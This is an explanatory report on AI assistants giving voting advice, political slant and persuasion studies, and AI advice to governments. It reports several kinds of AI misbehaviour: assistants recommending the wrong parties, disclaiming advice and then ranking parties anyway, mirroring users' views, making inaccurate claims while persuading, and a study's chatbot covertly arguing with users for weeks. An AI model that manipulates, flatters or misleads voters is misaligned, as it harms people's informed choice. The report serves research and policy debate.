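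For each profile, the researchers asked whom the user should vote for and what percentage of the user's views matched each party. They asked each question ten times in each assistant, which produced 200 answers.

Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), the preliminary report from April, gives figures for the two leading parties, the governing Fidesz and the opposition party Tisza:

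| Voting advice, ten runs each | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz profile: named Fidesz as the best fit | 5 | 10 |
| Tisza profile: named Tisza as the best fit | 0 | 1 |
| Tisza profile: mentioned Tisza at all | 2 | 7 |

Ten runs is a small sample. A model that names Tisza a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of never naming it in ten runs. But the difference between 15 correct answers out of 20 for Fidesz and one out of 20 for Tisza is far too large to be due to chance.

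ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile. DK was a small party with no serious prospect of reaching the 5% of votes needed to enter parliament. A voter who followed that advice would probably have wasted their vote, while Tisza won a two-thirds majority.

The percentages were no better. ChatGPT never scored Tisza, but it did score parties that weren't standing. For the same Fidesz profile, it put the match with the socialist party MSZP at 25–35% in one run and 60–70% in another. Gemini sometimes placed almost all the opposition parties at the same distance from Fidesz, although those parties disagree widely with each other.

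In July, Liberties published its findings on all five profiles. Simon reports in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that both systems often failed to identify the right party, and the problem was especially clear for Tisza.

Old information is a more likely cause of these results than favouritism towards the government. All of ChatGPT's answers to the Tisza profile discussed parties that were not standing in 2026, as if describing an earlier election in which Tisza had played no part. A second Hungarian test also counts against favouritism. It measured how often four chatbots repeated inaccurate campaign messages, and EDMO's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports that ChatGPT repeated none from Fidesz and made only one mistake over Tisza's.

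Both assistants often began by saying that they could not tell the user how to vote or calculate an exact match, but then ranked the parties anyway. Liberties suspects that this disclaimer makes the advice more convincing because it suggests caution. That is plausible, but the study did not test it on users.

Liberties also objects that the assistants reduced the choice to a comparison of values and ignored tactical voting, local candidates and the 5% threshold. Voters do need to know about these, but the formulas behind voting advice applications ignore them too. A DK supporter who got a perfect match on Voksmonitor would not have been warned about the threshold either. Claude did consider tactics in its Los Angeles advice, and an assistant with current polls could be more useful here than a questionnaire.

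### Invented voters in Wales

People rarely type in a party's complete set of positions. BBC Wales ran a test closer to ordinary use before the May 2026 election to the Welsh parliament, the Senedd. Its journalists posed as fictional voters and asked chatbots including ChatGPT, Copilot, Claude, Gemini and Grok whom they should vote for, along with factual questions. CARE reports that several gave inaccurate and confusing responses.

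A test like this can detect when an assistant invents a policy or misdescribes a candidate. It is less suited to judging whether the recommendation is right, because a voter with three or four stated opinions may fit several parties equally well. The assistant's best reply may be to ask another question. In Erikson's own trial, chatbots suggested candidates to watch after Erikson had told them very little.

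### The case for refusing

The Dutch authority wants companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. Brazil's electoral court banned such advice in March 2026. Liberties would allow such advice only from systems that meet high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability, and wants all others to send voters to official election sites or trusted voting advice applications.

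The measurements support a good part of this. An assistant that recommends the wrong party to at least 43% of test voters is not fit to choose one for them, and users have no easy way to notice the mistake. The errors are also concentrated on particular parties, so they don't cancel out across the electorate. A few companies could make the same mistake with millions of voters at once, or change their models' political behaviour without telling anyone. Erikson adds that companies selling advertising in their chatbots might let sponsors influence the answers.

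Making AI assistants refuse to give voting advice is difficult in practice. The Dutch authority found that the measures companies had announced to prevent such advice often failed. Even where one company's measures work, its competitors' may not. In the test that IO+ described, Copilot declined to express a preference but ChatGPT named a party, so a voter whom Copilot refused could get an answer from ChatGPT.

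Refusal also deprives voters of a useful way to learn about politics. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that people learned about as much from researching political issues with a chatbot as with a search engine. This is evidence against refusing every question about politics, but it is little evidence for or against recommending a party, because an assistant can explain what parties disagree about without picking one.

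Erikson argues that chatbots could help people whom other sources don't reach. Voting advice applications mostly attract educated voters who already follow politics, while a chatbot can explain a policy at any level, at any hour, without making anyone feel stupid. This is a strong argument for using chatbots to explain policies but a weaker one for using them to make recommendations, because the voters who know least about the parties are also the least likely to notice that an assistant has left out the party that suits them.

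### Sending voters to another tool

Where a good voting advice application exists, sending voters to it is clearly better than giving them the assistant's own ranking, because critics can inspect the application's statements and party positions and repeat the calculation. The Dutch authority makes a weaker argument. It says that Kieskompas and StemWijzer don't give voting advice, only information about which parties fit the user, but many people will see a list with one party at the top as advice.

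Many countries have no voting advice application, and where one exists, it may not cover every town council or mayoral primary. Developers have tried to fill the gap with AI tools, such as the Dutch keus.nl, which is built on Claude. In written answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government described such systems' answers as unreliable even under very strict instructions, and noted that they draw on patterns in training data instead of election information that experts have checked. A month earlier, the regional broadcaster RTV Utrecht had reported that one voting aid was recommending parties that were not on the ballot.

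If a model has no information about a village party's position on a bypass, even a strict instruction to be accurate can't supply it. IO+ describes a different design, a voting chatbot whose answers people have written by hand. It can cover only what its makers have prepared, but it can't invent a policy.

### Helping voters compare positions

A general-purpose assistant could also help voters reason about their choice without recommending a party or candidate. It would start from the official list of parties or candidates, find each one's position on the issues the voter cares about, link to the source, and say where it found none. The voter would then decide how much each issue matters. If the voter wants a score, software can apply a published formula to those positions and show the calculation.

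Erikson cites early research suggesting that chatbots are fairly reliable at identifying a party's position on an issue but inconsistent at matching positions to ideologies. If later research confirms this, it makes sense for the assistant to report the positions and for the voter or the formula to do the matching. This approach would also let an assistant answer in countries that have no voting advice application, so it is the most promising of the three for most voters.

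An assistant's comparison of parties or candidates can still mislead a voter. ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were usually incomplete in the States United test, and a comparison based on such a list would leave candidates out. Small parties publish less, so the comparison would have more gaps for them. An assistant can also influence a voter by how it orders and words a summary, and experiments have shown that chatbots instructed to argue for one side can change how some people plan to vote.

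Companies could use the Dutch authority's method to test such a system before each election, and Erikson proposes that independent auditors do so. Whoever runs the tests should publish the results for each party separately. In a contest between 15 parties, an assistant that matched every profile to the right party except those of one party's supporters would score 93%, while recommending rival parties to all of those supporters.

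## Political slant and persuasion in conversation

An assistant can influence a voter by how it describes the choice, even if it never names a party. In August 2024, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the American healthcare debate, beginning the question with either "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican". Neither answer was false, but the answer to the Democrat led with the Democrats' support for wider access and affordability, while the answer to the Republican led with Republican priorities such as lower costs and more consumer choice.

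The example comes from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). It shows that answers can lean politically, but not whether a reader would notice the lean or vote differently because of it. A reader can miss a strong lean, or notice it and discount the answer.

### How researchers measure slant

The simplest way to measure a model's political slant is a questionnaire. Researchers ask the model whether it agrees with a series of political statements and place it on a scale from left to right. Chupilkin's ratings of statements about the war in Ukraine were a test of this kind. Questionnaires are cheap and easy to repeat in many languages, but few users ask an assistant to fill one in. A model that has to choose between "agree" and "disagree" may also express an opinion that it would leave out of an ordinary answer.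 Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, add that many tests make the model play a character or sort it into a fixed ideological type, which can distort the result. Their own test covers specific topics and doesn't assign the model a character.

Researchers also send paired prompts from opposing sides, such as a request for an essay defending abortion rights and another for one defending restrictions, and compare the effort, length and caveats in the two replies. This method is closer to real use, but an assistant could pass by writing two equally inaccurate essays. Equal treatment can also mislead when the evidence strongly favours one side.

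Researchers can also ask supporters of different parties to rate the same answers. If Democrats and Republicans both think an answer leans left, their politics can't easily explain the rating. But raters can't notice that an answer leaves out a fact they have never heard of, and they may mistake an unwelcome truth for bias.

All three methods need a definition of neutrality. Cen and colleagues asked models which presidential candidate best fitted various adjectives. The models often linked Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate". These answers are slanted if neutrality means describing both candidates equally favourably, but perhaps not if it means reporting how most people describe them.

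### Sixteen million answers about one election

Cen and colleagues, most of them at MIT, wrote 573 questions about the 2024 US election and asked each in 22 ways, which made over 12,000 prompts. They put these to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November. They collected 16 million answers in total, according to Kulp (2025), *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

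Some prompts began with a statement about the user, such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". To see how much this changed the answers, the researchers used software that turns each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the distance between two lists, u and v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and 1 when they have nothing in common. Every model responded to steering, meaning its answers changed with what users said about themselves. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers changed most and GPT-4's generally changed least. GPT-4o was especially sensitive to the user's party.

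This measure can't show whether a change was political or favoured anyone. Some variation would have occurred anyway, since answers to identical prompts differed even at temperature zero. But answers varied more on questions about candidates than on plain facts about the election process, so noise probably doesn't explain all of the variation.

Steering also complicates tests of slant. An assistant that gave Democrats a Democratic account of every issue and Republicans a Republican one would look balanced on average. David Rand, a Cornell University researcher who studies persuasion by AI, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI tends to mirror users' biases and describe candidates from the voter's point of view. Some adaptation is useful, because voters who mention their politics may want to know how a policy fits their views. Cen suggested to Kulp that assistants start with a fairly generic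 answer and then let the user shape the conversation.

The answers also changed during the campaign. On 3 September, the wording of answers from several Claude and GPT models shifted and did not shift back, although no announced update explained it. The changes were mild, but they mean that a test from July may not describe how the same product behaves in October.

The researchers used the API, not the consumer apps, and cut answers off after 128 tokens. All the models they tested are now old. An MIT team studying the 2026 midterms told the *New York Times* that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

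### What the companies report

OpenAI described its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which uses 500 prompts on 100 topics, from neutral questions to emotionally charged ones. MediaPost reports that biased answers usually presented a political opinion as the model's own, covered one side too heavily or amplified the user's emotive language. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models and showed the most bias on the charged prompts. In its 2026 post on election safeguards, OpenAI repeated its commitment to neutrality but gave no new score.

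OpenAI also found signs of political bias in under 0.01% of real ChatGPT responses, according to *OpenAI Reports 30% Reduction in Political Bias with GPT-5*, but that is a percentage of all responses, including recipes and computer code. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touch on politics, public policy or social issues, according to an Anthropic analysis cited in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). If the share is similar for ChatGPT, fewer than about one in 575 of its political responses would show signs of bias. That rate is still low, but it depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias.

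*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an automated test that uses paired prompts to measure whether a model treats opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. According to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness*, the test used 1,350 paired prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above GPT-5 and Llama 4 and about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

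A score of 95% doesn't show whether the failures all favoured the same side. The score also depends on the grader, which was Claude. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts, and the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A model's score can therefore change depending on whether the grader counts polite evasion as equal treatment.

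Anthropic has published its prompts and method, so outsiders can repeat the test, and three outside organisations are working with it on a broader review of how its models handle free expression. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* points out that OpenAI's evaluation had no independent review and left out answers based on web search. Leaving out web search is a serious omission, because an assistant can also pick up a slant from the pages it retrieves. Forum AI's independent test can't confirm or refute either company's score, because its headline result for elections doesn't separate political lean from other faults.

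### A scale built for two parties

OpenAI wrote all its prompts in American English about American issues. It says early findings suggest that the results apply globally, but there are good reasons to doubt this.

A test that compares only two political sides can't detect whether an assistant leaves out the others. The chatbots tested by the Dutch data protection authority, for example, could have appeared balanced in a left-right comparison, even though they almost never recommended parties in the centre.

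A single left-right scale also hides differences between parties. Suppose −1 means left and +1 means right. A party that wants generous welfare and strict limits on immigration might score −1 on economics and +1 on culture. Its average would be 0, the same as for a party that is moderate on both. An assistant could praise one of these parties and disparage the other without showing any slant on this scale.

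Political issues also differ between countries. Public health insurance divides the main American parties, but many European conservatives support it, and an American set of prompts is unlikely to cover Catalan independence. A fairer test would start from each country's own parties and disputes. This takes much more work, because the 15 parties in the Dutch test make 105 pairs to compare, while two parties make one.

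### Persuasion on instruction

Experiments on persuasion usually tell the model which side to take. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 models, which argued for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

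The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points, and the August 2024 version by just under 9. The two were probably the same size, so the difference probably comes from later training. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points, and giving it personal information about the participant added 0.4.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than a short message it had written, and 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for either interactive or tailored messages over a generic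 one. The two studies roughly agree on tailoring, but Hackenburg and colleagues' result on conversation is probably more reliable because their sample was large enough to detect modest differences.

A study in *Nature* by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbot persuasion during three national elections. Participants rated the candidates, then talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them.

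| Country | Participants | Candidates | Shift among opponents, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | over 2,300 | Harris, Trump | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | Carney, Poilievre | about 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki | about 10 |

Of the two figures for Trump, 1.51 points comes from Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, and 2.3 from Czarnek, in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Either way, the American effects are modest, although the larger one is about four times that of traditional campaign advertisements. About a third of the American effect lasted a month, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Rand said that roughly one in 25 American participants and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported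 changing how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

Americans are not necessarily harder to persuade. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift in the study was among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. Most voters had probably thought much less about it than about Trump and Harris. This suggests that chatbots have the most influence where opinions are least settled, which would include many local elections.

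*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues report two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

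The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Telling the model to use facts was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If voting works the same way, a chatbot could affect an election by getting one side's supporters to turn out, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this. But signing a petition takes less effort than voting, so the comparison is uncertain.

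### More facts, less accuracy

Stopping the chatbot from using facts cut its persuasive effect by more than half in the Canadian experiment and by 78% in the Polish one. But chatbots' factual claims are not always true. In the large UK experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.

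Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. The chatbot would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation in the study contained about one inaccurate claim.

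The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. Rand's explanation for the inaccuracies is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs out of true ones.

In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims. Paired prompts could easily miss this kind of slant, because two essays can be equally long and thorough while one contains more errors. Political labels also vary between countries. Waldron calls the other candidates left-leaning, while Science in Poland calls them centrist.

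Factual argument can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) In one study that Waldron describes, the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than any special trust in AI.

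These conversations used the same kind of persuasion as the election experiments, but for conclusions better supported by evidence. The British study is closer to everyday use because its participants were looking for information. They learned about as much from researching politics with a chatbot as with a search engine.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball, and people noticed immediately. A company that wanted to influence its users would probably be more subtle. Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment to test whether subtler influence would work.

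Researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

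The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects would be equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, though the 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from no effect.

The main obstacle was that the chatbot had too few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers chose the topic because it relates to everyday questions about jobs and money, and they added news stories and suggested questions to encourage such conversations. Even so, 40% of participants in the hidden-persuasion group never saw basic income mentioned. When the chatbot did bring it up, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

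Timing explains part of the tenfold gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while many of the hidden arguments were weeks old. Among people who had discussed a relevant subject in the previous 24 hours, the hidden arguments had an estimated effect of 0.14, about two-fifths that of the open conversation. That estimate is less reliable because these people were not a random group.

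Velez and colleagues say that participants noticed the hidden persuasion, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. On a five-point scale, the persuasion group rated the chatbot only 0.13 points higher for "trying to persuade" them than the control group did. They trusted it as much and used it about as often, though they were slightly less willing to keep using it. Only about half of the persuasion group received the arguments because of the experiment, so the difference among those people might be about 0.26 points, equivalent to one in four raising their rating by a point. Most probably noticed nothing, even though they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion.

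AI assistants can be less persuasive when people suspect them of political bias. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus view of economists with people who held a common misconception. It was less persuasive when participants saw it as politically biased. Distrust therefore offers some protection against manipulation, but it also makes false beliefs harder to correct.

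### From experiments to ordinary questions

None of these effect sizes applies directly to a voter who asks an assistant to explain a pension reform. In most of the experiments, researchers chose the topic, told the model which side to argue for and paid people to take part. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to change the voter's mind and may well present both sides.

The assistant could still influence the voter if its answer leaned one way. The closest evidence is a smaller test within the field experiment. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view of it and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Slanted answers can therefore shift opinions once a conversation is about the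 subject, although the researchers created this slant deliberately.

How much this matters in an election depends on how many people ask AI assistants about it. In late September 2026, 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. The share of people who ask is much higher, because someone who asks about the election in one of 200 conversations adds little to these percentages. Pew put the share at 8% of US voters.

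Suppose slanted answers change the votes of one in fifty people who ask an assistant, and 8% of voters ask. That would change 0.16% of all votes, which would matter only in a very close race, and only if the answers mostly leaned the same way. If assistants mirror their users' views, the effects on the result could largely cancel out, while voters on each side become more certain that they were right.

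A better estimate would come from an experiment that randomly gives people a standard assistant or one carefully checked for balance, lets them ask it anything during a campaign, and then compares what the two groups know and how they vote.

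## Advising ministers, legislators and officials

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he quite often asked AI tools for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes two of his typical questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Bad advice can do more harm when a prime minister follows it than when a voter does, because a prime minister's decisions can affect a whole country.

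Kristersson named ChatGPT and Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, according to iAfrica. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a cybersecurity researcher at Karlstad University, responded that "you have to be very careful". UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reports that Kristersson's spokesperson said he did not give the tools sensitive information.

In September 2026 the Swedish government appointed an investigator to analyse how the principle of public access, which gives people a right to see official documents, applies when authorities use AI (Regeringskansliet, *Tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen analyseras med anledning av ökad användning av AI*, 2026). In October it blocked ChatGPT and Claude (Euronews, *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why*, 2026). According to Ζώταλη's *Σουηδία* (2026), the government was concerned that people might enter sensitive information.

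The stated reason concerned what people type in, not the quality of the advice. The government has not turned against AI. Kristersson presented a new cabinet in December, and its business minister called AI the government's most important issue alongside the climate, according to *Nya näringsministern* (Cavling, 2026).

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister. Diella had started as a virtual assistant that helped people apply for official documents. Rama promised that it would make public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, "100% free of corruption", according to the BBC's *World's first AI minister will eliminate corruption, says Albania's PM*. Opposition members boycotted the vote on the new government's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament (Fortune,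 2025).

Diella has less power than its title suggests. The president's decree made Rama directly responsible for Diella (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). On 17 November 2026, more than a year after the appointment, Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system.

The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar, më shumë transparencë*, a government page, describes the plan for Diella to collect a company's records from more than 40 public registers, so that bidders no longer have to gather the paperwork themselves. Diella would also oversee how officials write technical specifications, set the maximum price and evaluate bids. Rama has announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

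Nobody can yet measure whether this system reduces corruption. Any future test will have to account for earlier reforms, because by Rama's figures the share of procurement procedures without competition had already fallen from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% last year, before work on the new system began.

But formal competition does not guarantee an honest result. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged the agency's director and deputy director but indicted nobody, and that Diella's own development was not among the tenders in question. According to Tirana Times, prosecutors also say suspects used threats and violence to make rival companies withdraw their appeals.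 If this is true, even perfect scoring software would not have stopped the scheme, because much of the pressure came after the bids were scored.

The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026. The assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed, explain EU law and suggest responses during debates. The other 57 members would not get one. Because 83 is very close to the government's 82 votes, the assistants may all be for the governing party. If so, they would give that party an advantage in debates, even if their answers were balanced.

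### What an adviser does

A good adviser sets out the options, including ones the minister hasn't thought of, and estimates the likely results of each. The adviser also warns the minister about mistaken assumptions and keeps their conversations confidential.

Researchers have tested some of these tasks much more than others. Kristersson's question about what other countries have done is mostly a request for facts, so the tests of news answers give some idea of how reliable the reply would be. The false-premise tests are relevant to whether an assistant would warn a minister who starts from a wrong figure. Secrecy depends mainly on the supplier's systems and contract, so it can't be measured by testing the answers.

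Time savings are a poor substitute for such tests. OpenAI reports that public servants in a Pennsylvania pilot saved about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks with ChatGPT, according to Euronews (2025). That may be a good reason to use it for paperwork, but it doesn't show that officials would get good advice from it.

### Four hundred foreign-policy decisions

The most systematic test of AI advice to governments covers only how models choose between options they are given. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) asked seven models what a country should do in 400 invented situations. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI.

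In one scenario, country A has declared a border treaty with country B void. The disputed area contains valuable resources, and A's analysts think their forces could at least match B's there. The model has to advise A either to accept the treaty or to send troops into the area and negotiate from there. The researchers replaced A and B with real pairs of countries, such as India and Pakistan or the United States and Mexico. Doing this across all the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

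Some scenarios fit many more pairs than others. To stop these from dominating the results, the researchers calculated how often a model chose each option within each scenario, then averaged across scenarios. A scenario with 1,500 versions therefore counts no more than one with 60.

The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2 72B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They differed most on the use of force, the only subject where the differences were statistically significant. GPT-4o and Claude were among the least likely to recommend force, and Qwen2 and the smaller Llama were the most likely. The smaller Llama recommended it much more often than the larger one, so a government can't assume that two versions of a model will give similar advice.

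The options offered had a large effect on the models' recommendations. Gemini often recommended force when it had only two options, but mostly chose a middle option, such as threatening force, when one was added. On intervention abroad, every model was less likely to recommend the strongest action once a milder one was available. An official who writes the list of options can therefore strongly influence the advice, perhaps without realizing it. A human adviser given the border scenario would probably object that there are more than two choices, and propose arbitration.

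### How the advice changed with the country

The researchers compared the advice for five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and India.

| Subject | Example of the choice | Difference between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Use of force | Accept a border treaty or send troops | More force for the US and UK |
| Intervention | Stay out of another state's politics or act against its government | Generally less intervention for China and Russia |
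| Cooperation | Join or reject a trade deal | More refusals for China, Russia and India |
| Alliances | Resist a rising power or side with it | Resistance was the most common advice for all five |

In more than half of cases with two options, Gemini, Qwen2 and the smaller Llama advised the United States and the United Kingdom to use force. No model advised force that often for China, Russia or India. Cooperation was still the usual advice, at over 75% for every model and country.

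It isn't clear which countries benefit from this advice, because restraint could save a country from a disastrous war or cost it territory. Jensen and colleagues stress that the scenarios have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures a model's tendencies rather than its accuracy.

The opponents also differ. In the border scenario, the United States faces Mexico, while China faces Russia, which has nuclear weapons. An unbiased adviser might recommend more caution to China. The researchers repeated the analysis using only scenarios that all five countries shared, and the results were mostly the same. This rules out the explanation that some countries got more warlike scenarios. But opponents can still differ within a shared scenario, and the researchers say that particular pairs need further study.

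One proposed explanation for the pattern is the type of government, perhaps because the training data describes democracies and autocracies differently. India fits this explanation poorly, because it is a democracy but no model treated it like the United States or the United Kingdom on the use of force. Five countries are also too few to separate the effect of government type from that of wealth, geography or military strength. A better test would keep the opponent and the balance of forces fixed and change only the name of the country asking for advice.

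All the questions were in English. Since models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese, a Chinese official who asked in Chinese might get different advice.

### War games and newer models

Earlier researchers mostly used war games, in which models play countries or respond to a developing crisis. Jensen and colleagues describe the findings of the first studies, from around 2024, as mixed. In one study, models sometimes escalated unpredictably, even to nuclear weapons. Another found that AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. A third found that rewording a prompt could change the recommended action even when the prompt's meaning stayed much the same.

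These findings are compatible, because the result of a war game depends on its rules, the models and the instructions. Sensitivity to wording is the most worrying finding for a real adviser, because two officials could describe the same crisis in slightly different words and get opposite recommendations, each with a persuasive justification.

All seven models in the benchmark date from 2024, and their developers have since released much more capable ones. Better reasoning might make a model more consistent, but it would not determine how much risk a government should accept. The researchers kept most of their scenarios private so that they could test later models on questions new to those models. The 2024 percentages are a useful baseline for such a test but poor evidence about the assistants a minister would use now.

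### Agreement, dependence and secrecy

An assistant may tell ministers what they want to hear. Models adapt their answers to the political views users reveal, and ministers' questions often show which option they prefer. Asking the assistant whether to do the opposite, as Kristersson does, partly protects against this. But a model can write a fluent case for almost anything on request, so a fluent counterargument isn't necessarily a good one.

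Researchers could easily adapt the benchmark to measure this problem. They would give a model each scenario twice, once with the minister leaning towards the first option and once towards the second, and count how often its recommendation changed to match the minister's leaning.

Dependence on a few suppliers is a separate worry. Suppose five governments each have a human adviser who misses a certain warning sign one time in ten. If the advisers' mistakes are independent, all five will miss it one time in 100,000. If all five governments instead rely on the same AI model, and it misses the sign equally often, they could all miss it one time in ten. Human advisers often read the same reports, so their mistakes also overlap, but probably not this much.

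Most governments would also rely on a foreign company that could change or withdraw the model. Albania's own state agency developed Diella, but Rama told the BBC that the team working on the procurement model was partly international. According to the Albanian Government, he has also said that the country will work with Nvidia and Microsoft. Jensen and colleagues recommend that institutions test models against their own standards and adapt the models before using them. A large defence ministry can do this, but a small country's foreign ministry may not have the staff.

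Good advice is hard to reconcile with secrecy, because an assistant that knows nothing confidential can give only general answers. Its answers improve as the minister reveals more about the negotiations or the intelligence. Even a question that contains no secrets can show what a government is considering. Running the assistant on the government's own computers would reduce the risk from outside suppliers, but officials would still have to control who could read the conversations.

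### Responsibility and the comparison with human advisers

AI assistants should be judged by whether ministers make better decisions with them than without them. Mistakes alone do not justify a ban, because human advisers make them too. Aides flatter ministers, misremember facts and pursue their own careers, and ministers have started wars on bad human advice.

The benchmark can't show whether the models are more aggressive than diplomats or generals, because the researchers did not give the scenarios to human experts. They propose doing so in future, though that still wouldn't show whose advice was better.

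Human advisers are also accountable, since a parliament can call them to give evidence and a minister can dismiss them. An assistant can't be held accountable in this way, so officials might use it to avoid their own responsibility. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats one observer's joke about unpopular decisions: "blame the bot." Rama's legal responsibility for Diella is a sensible safeguard against this, but it establishes only who is politically accountable. A company that loses a tender also needs to know which official approved the decision and why.

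The case for AI advice is strongest when the advice is one opinion among several and a named person makes the decision, as in the use Kristersson described.

### The dispute over decision-making power

In November 2026 AI companies argued publicly about whether AI should do more than advise. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. Supporters of this view compare it to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the statistics show that the cars are safer.

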